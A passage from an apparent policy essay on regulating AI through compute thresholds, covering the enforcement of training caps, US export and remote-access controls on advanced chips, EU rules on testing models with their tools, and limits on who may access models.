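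Ord had acknowledged these plateaus but expected developers to push them back, and on most of the tests they have since done so. The analysis concerns tokens, so it provides little evidence about tools. On the swapping puzzles, for example, a small program helped far more than longer reasoning did. Ruiloba Portilla also did the work on a MIRI fellowship, and MIRI's treaty depends on training thresholds, although the post openly discusses the weaknesses of those thresholds.

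Developers can also use the results of long reasoning to train a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, ran its model thousands of times in a search that looked many moves ahead. Its developers trained the model to predict the moves the search favoured without searching, then ran the search again with the stronger model. Ord warns that language models might improve through the same loop. Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss than the first argument, because the cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year. Aguirre's total would include the compute used to generate such training data, which a threshold based only on the final training run would leave out.

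Ord sees a deeper problem with adding running compute to the legal thresholds, which are meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones. The amount of compute a model uses when running depends on its user, so a regulator would need to know what thousands of customers were doing. As a compromise, he suggests covering models trained with as little as $10^{24}$ operations if their developers have also trained them to benefit from long reasoning. He admits this makes the rule more complicated.

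### Why regulators still count compute

Limits are still based on compute despite these objections because the alternatives are harder to check. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the advantages of compute: officials can measure it, detect it and deny it to people, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. An agent's permissions have none of these properties. For example, an inspector who can count the chips in a building can't see from outside which bank accounts a model can use.

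In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's and Aguirre's, to find where enforcement would fail. They divide the task into supervising known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. The first two look feasible even under a low cap, because inspectors can cut the power to a data centre as a last resort and one company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the most advanced chips.

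Hidden data centres are the hardest place to enforce these limits. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in specific buildings. However, it looked only for large sites, and it could trace most of the other chips to an owner.

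Whether anybody can enforce a cap on training depends on its size. At the MIRI draft's rate per chip, 10,000 chips would need about three years to reach Aguirre's limit of $10^{27}$ operations, so a secret project would probably need a building large enough to detect. Reaching MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations would take 1,000 chips about 11 days. Better tools and longer reasoning are reasons to lower a cap on training, but a lower cap is easier to break in secret.

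*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine but aren't enough to regulate AI on their own. Anderljung and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, with compute as an initial filter and a new risk assessment whenever someone found an important way to improve a released model. This is the most defensible use of the thresholds, but it means the actual limit on capability has to come from something else.

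### From owning chips to using them

American export controls do set a hard limit, but it covers possession of chips and not their use. Since October 2022 the US has restricted which advanced chips companies may ship to China. A Chinese company could get round a rule about destinations by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad, so from November 2023 the licence requirement also depended on where the buyer had its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

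A Chinese laboratory could still rent chips. It could send its program to a data centre in another country, run it there, and download the result without any chip changing hands. As with Hardy's compiler, the check covered who held the authority but not on whose behalf they used it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such a customer after buying its chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

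The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large order between them.

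This limits the speed of computation, not the total amount. A company that rented slightly less than the threshold for a year could perform about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations at the MIRI draft's rate, more than the EU's threshold. It might also rent from several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training, which works best with all the chips in one place, but Ord points out that running a model is much easier to spread across locations. The rule therefore probably restricts training new models more than running large numbers of agents.

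A limit on use also works only if someone can identify the user. The requirement applies when the chip supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so suppliers and data centres must investigate their customers and the customers' owners. It is easier to invent a company name than to fake a shipment of chips. It is too early to tell how often such checks will fail.

The US had meanwhile loosened its limit on possession of advanced chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. To control how the chips are used, BIS requires exporters to describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote access and to list certain intended remote users, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200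 Chips to China and Macau*.

### Testing a model with its tools

Export controls still don't distinguish a model that answers questions from one that can move money. Testing rules come closer to making that distinction. Under the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers should test a model with harnesses and tools like those it will have in use. They must also update their risk report if new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act until a European standard replaces the Code, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

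The leading companies had similar provisions in their safety frameworks in 2025. Google aimed to test its models with suitable harnesses, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build. OpenAI's framework covered agents that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, including important ones used only inside the company. It also called for a new assessment after a significant change in how OpenAI offered a model. Anthropic's policy called for a full reassessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A fixed interval is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a particular tool has made a difference.

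These provisions treat a model's abilities as dependent on its tools, much as robot standards require new measurements after a refit. But the provisions apply to the developer, who can test the model only with tools it knows about. A company that buys access to a model and connects it to its own payroll system is in the position of a robot integrator, and the developer may never learn about the connection. The tests also limit capability only if someone acts on the results by withholding the model or restricting what it can access.

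### Limits on who may use a model

The US order that barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 limited who could use the models but left their abilities and tools unchanged. Restricting access reduces the number of people who might misuse a model, but it doesn't stop an approved user's agent from deleting the wrong database.

The government has also dropped a plan to control the export of some models' weights. The plan was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which officials never enforced, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed it along with most of the other controls. The new licences govern large supplies of computing, so a Chinese company can still download an open-weight model, run it on fewer rented chips than the threshold, and connect it to any tool.
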